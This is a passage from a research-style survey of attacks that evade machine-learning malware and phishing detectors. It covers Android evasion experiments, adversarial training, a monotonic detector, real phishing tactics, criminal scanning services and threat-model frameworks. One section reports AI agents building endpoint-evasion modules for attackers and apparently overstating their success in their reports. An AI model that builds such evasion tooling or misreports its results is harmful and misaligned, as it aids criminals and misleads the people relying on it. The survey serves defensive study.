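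This attacker was not completely ignorant, because the program still ruled out gadgets that changed none of the surrogate's features. A follow-up study, *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), separates attackers who know the features from those who don't. It describes a blind attacker who draws from all 33,280 pieces of code in the collection, many of which duplicate one another or add nothing that the usual 10,000 features register. An attacker who knows the features can reduce the collection to 3,143 distinct changes. This avoids wasting submissions on changes that make no difference, even if the attacker has no idea how the detector weighs the features.

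Random choice also did about as well as three more elaborate attacks, which use a detector's score to decide which changes to keep. The target gave no scores, so these attacks used the surrogate's. Over all pairs, they succeeded between 56.6% and 65.2% of the time, which shows that a surrogate's scores can be almost useless for choosing changes. Two of the three were designed for an attacker who sees the target's scores, and these results give little evidence of how they perform with that access.

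The random attacker's success came from the stock of benign code, the weakness of the detectors and the 20 attempts. Hiding the features more carefully would do little to change any of these.

### Training detectors on evasive apps

A defender can try to remove the weakness by adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues did this in 15 rounds, using the Drebin features. In each round they trained a new agent against the detector, then retrained the detector with every evasive app the agent had found, labelled as malware. The agent had white-box access, so it received the detector's score after every change and could make unlimited submissions. Its reward was the resulting fall in the score.

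They repeated the procedure with APG, an attack by Pierazzi and colleagues that always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most. They then ran both attacks, again with white-box access, against both sets of hardened detectors.

| Attack used to train the detector | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT protected the detectors better against both attacks, including the one they had not seen. The team attributes this to the variety of changes the detectors trained on. APG keeps choosing from the same few promising changes, so a detector can learn to recognise those without learning much else. REPLICANT's agent tries many combinations while it is still learning, and the team kept all the ones that worked.

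The averages cover seven detectors, some of which did poorly. One neural network still let through 51.2% of APG's apps after training against REPLICANT. Training a plain linear model against APG did not help, and APG afterwards got every app past the model.

The extra protection also lowered the detectors' average F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month of use, from 80.4% to 74.8%. The linear model designed to resist evasion lost the most, falling from 78.7% to 60.8%. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, averaging 29.5% against 26.7%, though both averages are too low for a usable product. The altered apps may have prepared the hardened detectors for some of the ways malware later changed.

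### When the attacker gains new changes

The 15 rounds of training covered every gadget the attacker had. In practice, an attacker can harvest code from apps that the defender has never looked at. To test the effect of this, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half the gadgets and then gradually gave the attacker the rest.

When the attacker had the same half of the gadgets as the defender, REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time. Its success rate rose as the attacker gained more gadgets, reaching 91.3% with the full set. The attack success rate was even higher against detectors trained against APG, at 96.1%.

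The attack's success rate rose from 9.9% in the earlier test, where the defender had trained on all the gadgets, to about nine in ten when the defender had trained on half of them. In both cases the attacker knew everything about the detector and could use every gadget, so the gadgets missing from the defender's training accounted for the rise of about 81 percentage points. Correcting every wrong guess about the model, features and training year raised the label-only attack's success rate by 23.6 points.

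These two differences come from separate experiments, one with hardened detectors and a white-box attacker, the other with ordinary detectors and an attacker who saw only labels. Nobody has varied both assumptions on the same detectors. The gap is still wide enough to conclude that, in this experiment, the range of changes available to the attacker mattered more than the attacker's knowledge. A defender who tests a hardened detector against a white-box attacker limited to a fixed list of changes could report an attack success rate of 9% for a detector that a slightly better-equipped attacker would defeat almost every time.

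More varied training does not solve this. *Phantomware* (2026) argues that combining several attack algorithms and kinds of file manipulation did not make an earlier defence robust against unknown future malware. The better results from training against REPLICANT are consistent with that argument. The agent explored many combinations of its gadgets, and the detector learned to resist those combinations, but neither encountered the gadgets that the team had held back.

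### A detector that additions cannot help

Herzog and colleagues try to avoid this race by changing the form of the model. Their detector, MalSets, is designed so that adding something to an app can never lower its score. All three researchers also worked on REPLICANT, and they use the same collection of apps.

An ordinary model adds up positive and negative evidence, which is why enough harmless code can outweigh the malicious part. MalSets first turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers. For each position $j$ in the list, it keeps only the largest number that any feature produces. If $S$ is the set of features in the original app and $o$ the set that the attacker adds, then:

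$$r_j(S \cup o) = \max\big(r_j(S),\, r_j(o)\big) \ge r_j(S), \qquad \text{score} = b + \sum_j w_j r_j, \quad w_j \ge 0$$

An addition can only raise the largest number or leave it unchanged. Since no weight $w_j$ is negative, the score can't fall either. This holds for code the defender has never seen and for an attacker who knows every weight.

The drawback is that harmless features can no longer count in an app's favour. In the toy detector, a harmless program that is unsigned, uses the network and contains the vendor's text scores −0.5. If the vendor text could not lower the score, the program would score 2.5 and cause a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier detector of this type whose detection rate fell by about 13%. They say MalSets avoids this loss and matches the best existing detectors on unaltered apps.

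None of the five attackers tested by Herzog and colleagues got an app past MalSets, even with up to 100 additions per app. The design guarantees this result for attacks that only add code, so the test mainly confirms that the program implements the formula correctly. The guarantee does not hold if the attacker can remove or disguise features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are feasible but leave them out of their threat model. MalSets therefore does not require the model to be secret, but it still relies on the assumption that attackers can only add code.

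*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) already describes an attack that makes such changes, both adding features and disguising existing ones. Within ten queries, it got an average of 85% to 96% of apps past several academic detectors, depending on the dataset, while an earlier attack that only added code got 11% to 69% past them. The newer attack also used a different strategy, so the extra kinds of change may not account for all of the improvement.

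### Keeping a detector both current and robust

Malware changes over time even when nobody is attacking a particular detector, so a detector trained on old apps gradually gets worse. This drift also makes deliberate evasion easier. REPLICANT succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the target's training year, 78.7% on malware from the next year and 95.4% on malware from three years later. On the malware from three years later, random changes worked 87.6% of the time, more often than REPLICANT's trained agent did on malware from the training year.

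The usual remedy is to retrain the detector regularly. McFadden and colleagues simulated a human analyst who each month labels the 400 apps the detector is least sure about. They combined this labelling with adversarial training in several ways and averaged the results over three years.

| How the detector was maintained | F1 score on unaltered apps | White-box success | Label-only success |
|---|---|---|---|
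| Trained once | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on ordinary apps | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining on ordinary apps | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining with new evasive apps | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining nearly doubled the F1 score but did little to stop the attackers. A detector that was hardened and then retrained on ordinary apps lost part of its protection. A security team that updates a hardened model in the normal way could therefore weaken it without noticing, because its performance on ordinary malware would improve. Adding new evasive apps to each month's retraining avoided the problem.

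The very low success rates in the last row call for caution because the attackers in this test were fixed policies from the training period that did not learn from the defender's monthly updates. Adversarial training alone appears to hold these attackers to a 0.1% success rate, but REPLICANT reached 9.9% in the earlier test, where the attacks had full access to the hardened detectors. An attacker who kept retraining would probably do better against the monthly updates too, and one with new gadgets might do much better.

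An April 2026 study of Windows malware, Li, Akil and Bertino's *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found similar limits. It tested a detector that turns each program into an image and adapts every month with 500 newly labelled files. A white-box attack that changed the pixels directly succeeded every time, while a black-box attack that modified real programs succeeded about 13% of the time, even though the black-box attacker knew the type of features and could see the detector's scores.

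White-box knowledge may not explain the whole gap between 100% and 13%, because the two attackers also worked under different constraints. The white-box attacker could alter every pixel a little without having to produce a program that matched the new image, while the black-box attacker could only make changes that kept the program working. The 13% also depends on the detector, since the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against another Windows model.

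Adversarial training reduced the two rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%. But detectors trained on modified programs still failed every time against pixel changes, and those trained on pixel changes were generally no better than the original detector against modified programs.

The size of the permitted changes also mattered. The detector that let only 3.2% through had trained on small pixel changes, and when Li and colleagues made the changes four times as large, 75.9% got through. Training on the larger changes reduced this to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, compared with 70.3% for the original. The failure on larger changes is much like the one with the held-back Android gadgets, although the file format and kind of model are different.

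For attacks on real programs, Li and colleagues got the best balance by making evasive versions of recent malware only. Including evasive versions of older malware lowered the attack's success rate from 5.1% to 3.2%, but the detector then caught only 31.3% of ordinary malware, and each monthly update took 18 hours to prepare instead of less than one.

### How far the Android figures can be trusted

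McFadden and colleagues calculated how each gadget would change an app's features, but they did not build and run every altered app. A success in their results therefore means that the detector would pass the new list of features. It does not show that the app would still work, which is one of Pierazzi and colleagues' four conditions for a real attack.

Scano and colleagues found that transplanted code often breaks apps. When they tested Pierazzi's attack, they had to repair its software twice before the altered apps would run, and even then only 32 of 50 behaved as they had before. If the same share applied to REPLICANT, its average success would fall from 78.8% to about 50%, though this is a rough estimate because the two attacks add different amounts of code. Against one detector, the repaired attack also changed about 21 features per app, although its calculation had allowed for five.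 The rest came from supporting code that the transplanted pieces needed, and a calculation that omits such code gives a wrong estimate of what the detector measures.

This method of transplanting code can break apps, but evasion in general need not. In the same kind of test, 46 of 50 apps altered by Scano and colleagues' own attack kept their behaviour. The share of commercial scanners on VirusTotal that flagged the altered apps fell from 27% to 13%, although re-signing the apps alone had already lowered it to 22%. McFadden's team did not test any commercial product.

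The choice of test malware also affects the figures. The team attacked only apps that all seven detectors had caught, and these were probably among the easiest to detect. Malware that only just gets caught would presumably need fewer changes to evade detection, so the reported rates may be too low in this respect.

They may be too high in another respect. The attacker's training apps came from the same market as the defender's, in the same numbers and with equally good labels, whereas a real attacker may have a smaller or older collection. The surrogate trained on apps from the wrong year did just as well, which suggests that age matters little, but those apps also came from the same dataset. The experiment therefore measures how much guessing the wrong features reduces an attacker's success when the attacker's data is otherwise excellent.

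The threshold for labelling an app as malware made a large difference. In the main results, an app counts as malware if at least two VirusTotal scanners flag it. When the team required four, REPLICANT's average success rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, and the random attacker's rose from 59.4% to 81.8%. McFadden and colleagues explain that clearer labels gave the attacker better surrogates and added to the test malware. REPLICANT's 15-point rise is almost as large as the 17.8 points that an attacker lost by guessing the wrong feature set.

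## What real attackers are seen to do

Researchers carried out almost every attack described so far. They had time, skill and a reason to publish, while most criminals only need something that works. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics to get past learned detectors, and that companies have therefore given defences against cleverer attacks a low priority. The team came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton.

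In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two of them, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

The title "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is stronger than the paper's evidence. In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question "Do real attackers compute gradients?" with "We cannot prove it (yet)." Whether attackers compute gradients is also a narrower question than whether they study detectors. Skylight's researchers took Cylance's product apart and got malware past it without computing a gradient. McFadden's random attacker also evaded detection on Android without computing one.

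### Phishing pages that left a detector unsure

The paper's best evidence comes from an unnamed security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form. It scores each page and blocks or allows it based on the score. When the score is inconclusive, human analysts examine the page, and their labels help improve the detector.

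In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. It was uncertain about 9,174 of those that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers searched the screenshots for signs of deliberate evasion and stopped after finding 100 examples in about 4,600 pages. Most of the other pages were simply unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had changed its logo.

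| Tactic | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one tactic. Many of the tactics interfere with software that reads text in images, and phishers have used them against filters for decades. A phisher needs only a rough idea of the feature set to use them, and can get it by guessing that a detector looks for the same logo as the victim does.

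A finished phishing page does not show how much the attacker knew about the detector. A phisher might blur a logo on a hunch or after a hundred trials against a copy of the detector, and the result could look the same. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attacker could confirm what they knew.

The 100 pages also don't show how often evasion succeeds. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses them to study how people perceive such pages, and describes them as having bypassed the company's detector. But the original study shows only that the detector could not classify them with confidence and that they were passed to analysts. It does not report how many the analysts missed or how many reached a victim.

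### Why successful evasion is rarely recorded

A detector's doubtful cases are a poor place to look for attackers who have studied it. Biggio and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to push the score as low as possible, and a page with a very low score never reaches an analyst. Suppose that in one month phishers who guess put up 900 pages and phishers who have studied the detector put up 100:

| Who made the pages | Blocked | Sent to analysts | Allowed |
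|---|---|---|---|
| Phishers who guess | 720 | 90 | 90 |
| Phishers who studied the detector | 1 | 4 | 95 |

In this made-up month, the second group makes a tenth of the pages and more than half of those that get through, but only four of the 94 that analysts see. Someone who examined only those 94 pages would conclude that hardly anyone studies the detector.

Incident databases have a similar bias. An evasion appears in one only if somebody notices the attack, works out that a model misjudged it and publishes the finding. The company that sold the detector has little reason to help. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases are public because the researchers behind them wanted publicity, whereas a criminal with a working bypass wants to keep it secret.

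Recipient-reported messages that got past every filter are a better sample, because each is an attack the filters missed. But they include only attacks that somebody recognised.

This makes the lack of records only weak evidence that attacks by people who have studied detectors are rare, but it doesn't prove that there are many hidden ones. There is a separate reason to expect few in phishing. Lei's team found that about nine in ten phishing sites got past Chrome's filter unmodified, so most phishers had nothing to gain from studying it.

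### What a spammer can learn from Facebook

Another of the paper's case studies, on how Facebook fights spam, gives a better reason to think that some attackers can't study their target. A spammer has to get through four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, such as scripts making many requests. The second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third looks for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, such as posting very fast. Only the last layer uses classifiers to judge the content itself, and these are the models academic attacks usually target.

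A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human or wait before acting, and the same post may get different responses at different times. REPLICANT relied on repeated submissions and clear labels. Against Facebook, the first layer would block rapid repeated trials, and any responses the spammer got would be hard to interpret.

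Researchers seldom test real security detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on a real system. Of the 88, 63% were about images and 5% were about malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that real attackers can't see the gradients of a deployed network intrusion detector, that these detectors are not built for outsiders to query, and that the most practical attacks are blind changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. Nasr and colleagues showed with Gmail that gradient attacks can work on products in use, but they were researchers with Google's permission.

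Facebook's defence also relies on the low value of spam. Few people who see a spam post buy anything, so a spammer has to post a great deal, which makes the spammer easier to detect. Someone who carefully imitated an ordinary user could get past the third layer but would earn too little to justify the effort, so Facebook can accept missing such people. A company facing ransomware can't rely on this, because one successful intrusion may repay months of preparation.

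### Two evasion contests

The third case study is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could submit as many pages as they liked and saw each detector's exact score. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had used.

| Place | Queries | Last submission | What is known about the work |
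|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 | Two Kaspersky scientists, relying on expertise |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 | Began submitting on day 31 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 | One person, relying on expertise |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

Academic papers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least. But the person in third place finished a month earlier, working alone. The winners deliberately waited to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work, but the number of queries clearly did not measure it either. The fourth team's method probably took the least human effort.

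A defender who limits queries would therefore stop the automated attack first. The winners needed fewer than five queries for each combination of page and detector, so a limit strict enough to stop them would be difficult to enforce. They had first considered copying the detectors, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's filter, but that would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their own knowledge of web pages instead.

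In a similar contest in 2020, participants altered 50 malicious Windows programs. The winning defence, designed to counter attackers who query the detector, stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector, including that one, by hiding each program inside another program. They reported that known, simple techniques were enough.

### Private scanning services

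Criminals test their malware against detectors, and some pay counter-antivirus services to run the tests. These services offer the same kind of test as VirusTotal but don't alert antivirus vendors, whereas VirusTotal shares uploaded files with the companies whose products it runs.

On 27 May 2025 police seized one of the largest, AVCheck. According to The Hacker News (2025), the US Justice Department, working with Dutch and Finnish authorities, seized four domains and a server. Some of the domains belonged to related services that sold crypting, the use of software to make malware harder for antivirus programs to recognise. Bitdefender reports that investigators had made undercover purchases to confirm what the services did.

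Customers could use the two services together to alter a file, scan it, and alter it again if too many products flagged it. This is a query attack with label-only access, made against many products at once without their vendors seeing the queries. Limiting or monitoring queries to a vendor's own servers doesn't stop an attacker who gets the labels elsewhere.

Attackers work by trial and error. A customer learns that a file now passes but not which feature made the difference, and doesn't need to know. McFadden's Android experiment suggests how well this can work, since random additions with at most 20 attempts got 59.4% of malicious apps past the detectors. That attacker used a surrogate model to discard useless changes, so a criminal without one might do worse, but a paid service may allow far more than 20 attempts.

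The seizure shows that criminals were willing to pay for such tests, but not how well the tests worked. CyberScoop (2025) calls AVCheck a large-scale service, but neither its report nor the others give the share of tested files that later got past a victim's antivirus. Scanning a file also doesn't show how a product would react when the file runs, so a careful attacker has a reason to run the file against the complete product first.

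### Rehearsing on the real product

*Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* reports that the security company Sophos found attackers testing tools against its own endpoint products and those of CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Endpoint products run on each of a customer's computers, watch for signs of an attack and report them to the vendor. Sophos links the work to ransomware and data theft. Its director of threat intelligence told Help Net Security that the group was still active (*Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, 2026).

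The attackers had built a small laboratory of virtual machines, one running Sophos' product, one running CrowdStrike's and one with no endpoint product. The last machine is a control. If a tool fails there too, it is broken, and if it fails only on a protected machine, the product probably stopped it. Many academic attacks, including McFadden's, omit this check.

The attackers tried more than 70 techniques and took at least some of their ideas from security companies' published research. Nothing in Sophos' account suggests that they extracted a model or a list of features, as Skylight's team did with Cylance. They knew which techniques had worked elsewhere and could see whether each one worked here. Endpoint products also contain rules and signatures, so many of the techniques may have targeted parts that don't use machine learning.

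Sophos discovered the laboratory when an unfamiliar machine running its product appeared in a customer's account and set off alerts. Testing attacks on an installed product therefore risks discovery, which Skylight avoided by calling Cylance's scoring code from its own program. Disconnecting the test machine from the internet would keep the alerts from reaching the vendor, but would also disable any checks that run on the vendor's servers. Vendors are more likely to learn of attackers who stay connected, so this sample is biased too.

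### Whether AI has made study cheaper

The attackers used AI agents for much of the work. In a later report on the same group, Sophos (2026) says there were about 12 agents and calls the campaign one of the first provable cases of attackers using AI to drive their operations. One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others. Some of them read published research, chose techniques and prepared tests, and another ran the tools against the products. People reviewed the results and decided what to try next.

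This produced nearly 80 modules, which the attackers could combine. The agents reported that most attempts failed at first, but that almost all succeeded after several rounds. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support that claim, and it could not explain the discrepancy. The agents may have overstated their success, but Sophos also has a commercial interest in doubting that its product failed. Without an independent count, the campaign provides no usable success rate.

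In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos' AI team, said that the expensive part of cybercrime was building a tool that could produce varied attacks with no recognisable marks in common, not finding an evasive input. He expected Sophos to block most published academic attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale.

A generator with nearly 80 interchangeable modules is close to the tool Berlin described, and AI agents helped to build it. If he was right about which part of the job takes the most work, AI is reducing that work. The size of the reduction is uncertain because, although Sophos says that the agents saved human work, no comparable group did the same job without them. The case also involves faster testing, not a deeper understanding of any model, so it provides little evidence about whether AI makes features or weights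 easier to recover.

### Getting around the sensor

An endpoint product watches a computer through a sensor and can judge only what the sensor reports. Intruders don't need to know anything about the model's features to switch the sensor off, which they may be able to do with enough control over the computer, or to work from a computer they find without a sensor.

Let $q$ be the share of intrusions in which the sensor is missing or disabled, and $d$ the chance that the detector catches an intrusion when the sensor works. If nothing else would notice the intrusion, then:

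$$P(\text{caught}) = (1-q)\,d$$

Suppose $q$ is 30% and $d$ is 80%, so the defender catches 56% of intrusions. Making the model more robust might raise $d$ to 90% and the total to 63%. Reducing $q$ to 10% instead would raise the total to 72%. With these figures, a defender should first install the product on more computers and make it harder to disable. Sophos similarly recommends that customers install endpoint protection broadly, apply updates promptly and require more than a password to log in.

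At another company, the figures could favour deceiving the model over disabling the sensor. Disabling a sensor can also give the intruder away, because a computer that suddenly stops reporting is suspicious. A file the model wrongly passes raises no such alarm. As defenders get better at noticing silent computers, intruders have more reason to leave the sensor running and deceive the model.

### How well cheap tricks work

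The sceptics' case also has experimental support. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, tested 18 phishing detectors against 12 kinds of attack. They reasoned that phishing takes few resources, that most attempts fail, and that a phisher would rarely devote much to beating one detector. Their most realistic attacks therefore used changes to the website itself that required few resources.

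The realistic attacks lowered detection by only 3–10%, and some detectors showed no statistically significant loss (p = 0.22). The team calls these detectors immune, but the attacks may have had a small effect that the experiment could not detect.

Other attacks in the same study did far more damage. When the team changed both the website and the features computed from it, one detection rate fell from 95% to zero. Changing the features directly requires access to the detector's internal pipeline, which an ordinary phisher does not have.

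*Raze to the Ground* (2023) replied to an earlier version of this work and found that some of the easy changes had made pages look more malicious to the detectors. Its researchers analysed the features that such detectors commonly use, then designed 14 changes that left a page looking and working as before. An optimised search over these changes needed just 30 queries to get past all the detectors tested.

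The first attacks therefore had low success partly because the attacker made poor choices. Studying the features explains only part of the later improvement, because the second attack could also make more kinds of change and got feedback from the detector. Both teams attacked academic detectors, which lacked the extra layers that protect a service such as Facebook.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

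Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that most companies should not pay for models that resist deliberate evasion. Such models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Changing other parts of the system may reduce the risk for less money.

They support this with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are deliberate attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, while the robust model misjudges attacks only as often as it misjudges anything else. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally good when:

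$$c_a\,p\,(A-z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

The left side is the loss avoided when the robust model stops attacks, and the right side is the loss from its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

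Magika, Gmail's file-type model, provides a real value for $z$. Training it to resist ten-byte changes lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, about 2% of all files would have to come from attackers before the training did more good than harm, which is implausible for ordinary email. If an attack does 100 times as much harm, about one file in 5,000 would be enough. Both thresholds are underestimates, because larger changes still fooled the model after this training.

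The answer therefore depends heavily on how much an attack costs compared with an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack can cost orders of magnitude more, and they name fraud, malware and intrusion detection among the applications where the risk matters most. Their advice is more convincing for a typical company with a learned model than for one that sells a detector.

It also depends on $p$, which nobody has measured well, for the same reasons that successful evasion is rarely recorded. The value of $p$ can change quickly. If a vendor had estimated it from the number of people able to reverse-engineer its product, the vendor would have had to revise that estimate as soon as somebody published a ready-made bypass, as Skylight did with its list of text in 2019.

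## What standard threat models leave out

Defenders usually start a threat model from published frameworks that list threats to consider. STRIDE is a general checklist for software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the steps attackers take against AI systems.

The three are easier to compare in a hypothetical company whose mail server passes every attachment to a learned detector. The detector measures the file's features, computes a score and quarantines the file if the score reaches the threshold. Administrators can read the scores in a log, and the vendor retrains the model every month.

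### Three frameworks applied to one detector

Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised STRIDE in 1999. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat. A defender draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data that passes between them, then considers the six threats for each part.

| Threat | What a defender might write about the attachment detector |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fake update server sends the detector a false model |
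| Tampering | An intruder edits the model or the training labels |
| Repudiation | An administrator releases a quarantined file and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Outsiders get hold of the scores in the log |
| Denial of service | Huge attachments overload the scanner |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed file exploits a bug and takes over the scanner |

All six STRIDE categories are worth writing down, and the fourth, information disclosure, might have alerted Proofpoint to the scores in its email headers. But evasion doesn't obviously fit any of them. Anyone may email the company an attachment, so an attacker who sends malware that the model misjudges has not broken into anything. A defender could call this tampering, although the attacker has altered only their own file. Even then, STRIDE has no place to record what the attacker knew about the model.

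NIST's taxonomy deals with evasion directly. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For the attachment detector, a defender would list the threat as an integrity violation against a deployed model. The attacker controls "testing data", meaning the files the finished model receives, and may also have query access.

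The taxonomy has three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the answers to queries, and a gray-box attacker falls anywhere between them. Only the gray-box definition mentions knowledge of the features. Vassilev and colleagues call this knowledge a common assumption and note that it matters in fields such as cybersecurity, where software extracts features before the model is trained. They don't address how much of the feature set the attacker knows.

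Standard threat models treat black-box attacks as the most practical kind because they require only the access that ordinary users have. That is reasonable when the model runs on a company's server. But when a vendor installs the model on customers' computers, ordinary users have the whole model, and white-box attacks can be the practical ones, as they were with Chrome and Cylance.

ATLAS comes closest to describing how attackers study a detector. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, reprints many of its entries, and a defender could string several of them together into one attack on the attachment detector:

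- The attacker reads the vendor's published research. According to a copy of the catalogue kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, knowing the model's architecture helps the attacker build a more realistic stand-in.
- The attacker obtains or trains that stand-in, which MITRE D3FEND's *Create Proxy AI Model* describes as a way to simulate full access to the target offline. MITRE D3FEND's *Train Proxy via Replication* covers the version that Pearce and Landers used on Proofpoint.
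- The attacker makes evasive files against the stand-in, as in MITRE D3FEND's *Black-Box Transfer*, and checks that they work, as in MITRE D3FEND's *Verify Attack*.
- The attacker emails the file. MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model* names malware detection as a possible target.

D3FEND is meant to connect attacks to defences through the files, processes and other digital objects that both involve. Its pages for these five techniques list no such objects yet, so a defender cannot follow the links from attack to countermeasure.

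The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly, mostly in other directions. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 case studies in September 2025, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts 57 in the May 2026 release, along with about 101 techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents. They also describe a new filter that sorts techniques by maturity, or how strong the evidence is that they work. The lowest level, "feasible", covers techniques that have worked in research. The filter helps a defender choose which techniques to consider first, but it rates each technique in general, and a technique that works easily against one detector may fail against another.

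### Three "black-box" attackers

Three recent papers that each test a "black-box" attacker show the weakness of broad labels. Two have already come up: Li and colleagues' study of Windows detectors that adapt every month, and *Tarallo*, in which Digregorio and colleagues attack detectors that monitor running programs. The third, *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026), proposes a defence for classifiers in general.

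| What the attacker has | Li and colleagues | Digregorio and colleagues | Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the features | Their type, such as images or graphs | That they are sequences of API calls | Not stated, but the attack searches along individual features |
| Knowledge of the model | None | None | None |
| Answers from the target | Scores | None needed, because a surrogate supplies them | Labels |
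| Queries to the target | About 40 for each change made to the program | None needed | Unlimited in principle |
| Permitted changes | Edits that keep a Windows program working | Adding API calls | Any valid input |

The first two attackers would arguably be gray-box under NIST's definitions, since they know how the detector represents a program. The third probably would be too, because an attacker can't search along a feature without knowing what it is. Calling all three papers "gray-box" would not help, though, since the new label would hide the same differences.

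These differences affect which defences work. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues train many small models on different subsets of the features and use a random selection of them to answer each query. They judge the defence by how many queries an attacker then needs. This measure suits their attacker, but it doesn't show how well the defence would work against the attacker in *Tarallo*, who practises on a surrogate and needs no queries.

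The three attackers would also differ in how likely they are to attack the invented attachment detector. The sender of an email does not normally see its score, so Li's attacker would need the administrators' log or a private copy of the product. The attacker in *Tarallo* would need neither, but would have to know or guess that the detector runs attachments and records their API calls.

### How often the assumed access exists

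In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) checked academic assumptions against the way companies use AI. They listed the access required for each of the six attacks that researchers study most and turned the lists into an anonymous questionnaire. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI filled it in, 201 of them completely. Most worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and 13.7% worked for cybersecurity companies.

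All six attacks were possible against some participants' systems, but outsiders often lacked the access they require. About a third of participants let outsiders submit inputs and see the results, which is roughly what an attacker needs for black-box evasion (34.6%), copying a model (35.3%) and finding out whether a particular item was in the training data (37.3%). The other attacks require more access. Only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, 4.7% for backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), and 4.8% for inferring general properties of the training data from a model's weights. Few participants (6.6%) made their training data public, which would make it easier to poison.

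Grosse's team also asked how many queries an outsider could make, and compared the answers with the numbers that published attacks need.

| Number of queries | Participants who allow this many | Evasion attacks that need this many (of 11) | Copying attacks that need this many (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
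| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too many queries, since few companies set their limit at the number most evasion attacks need. That comparison makes the attacks look less practical than they are, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, and 24.1% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit.

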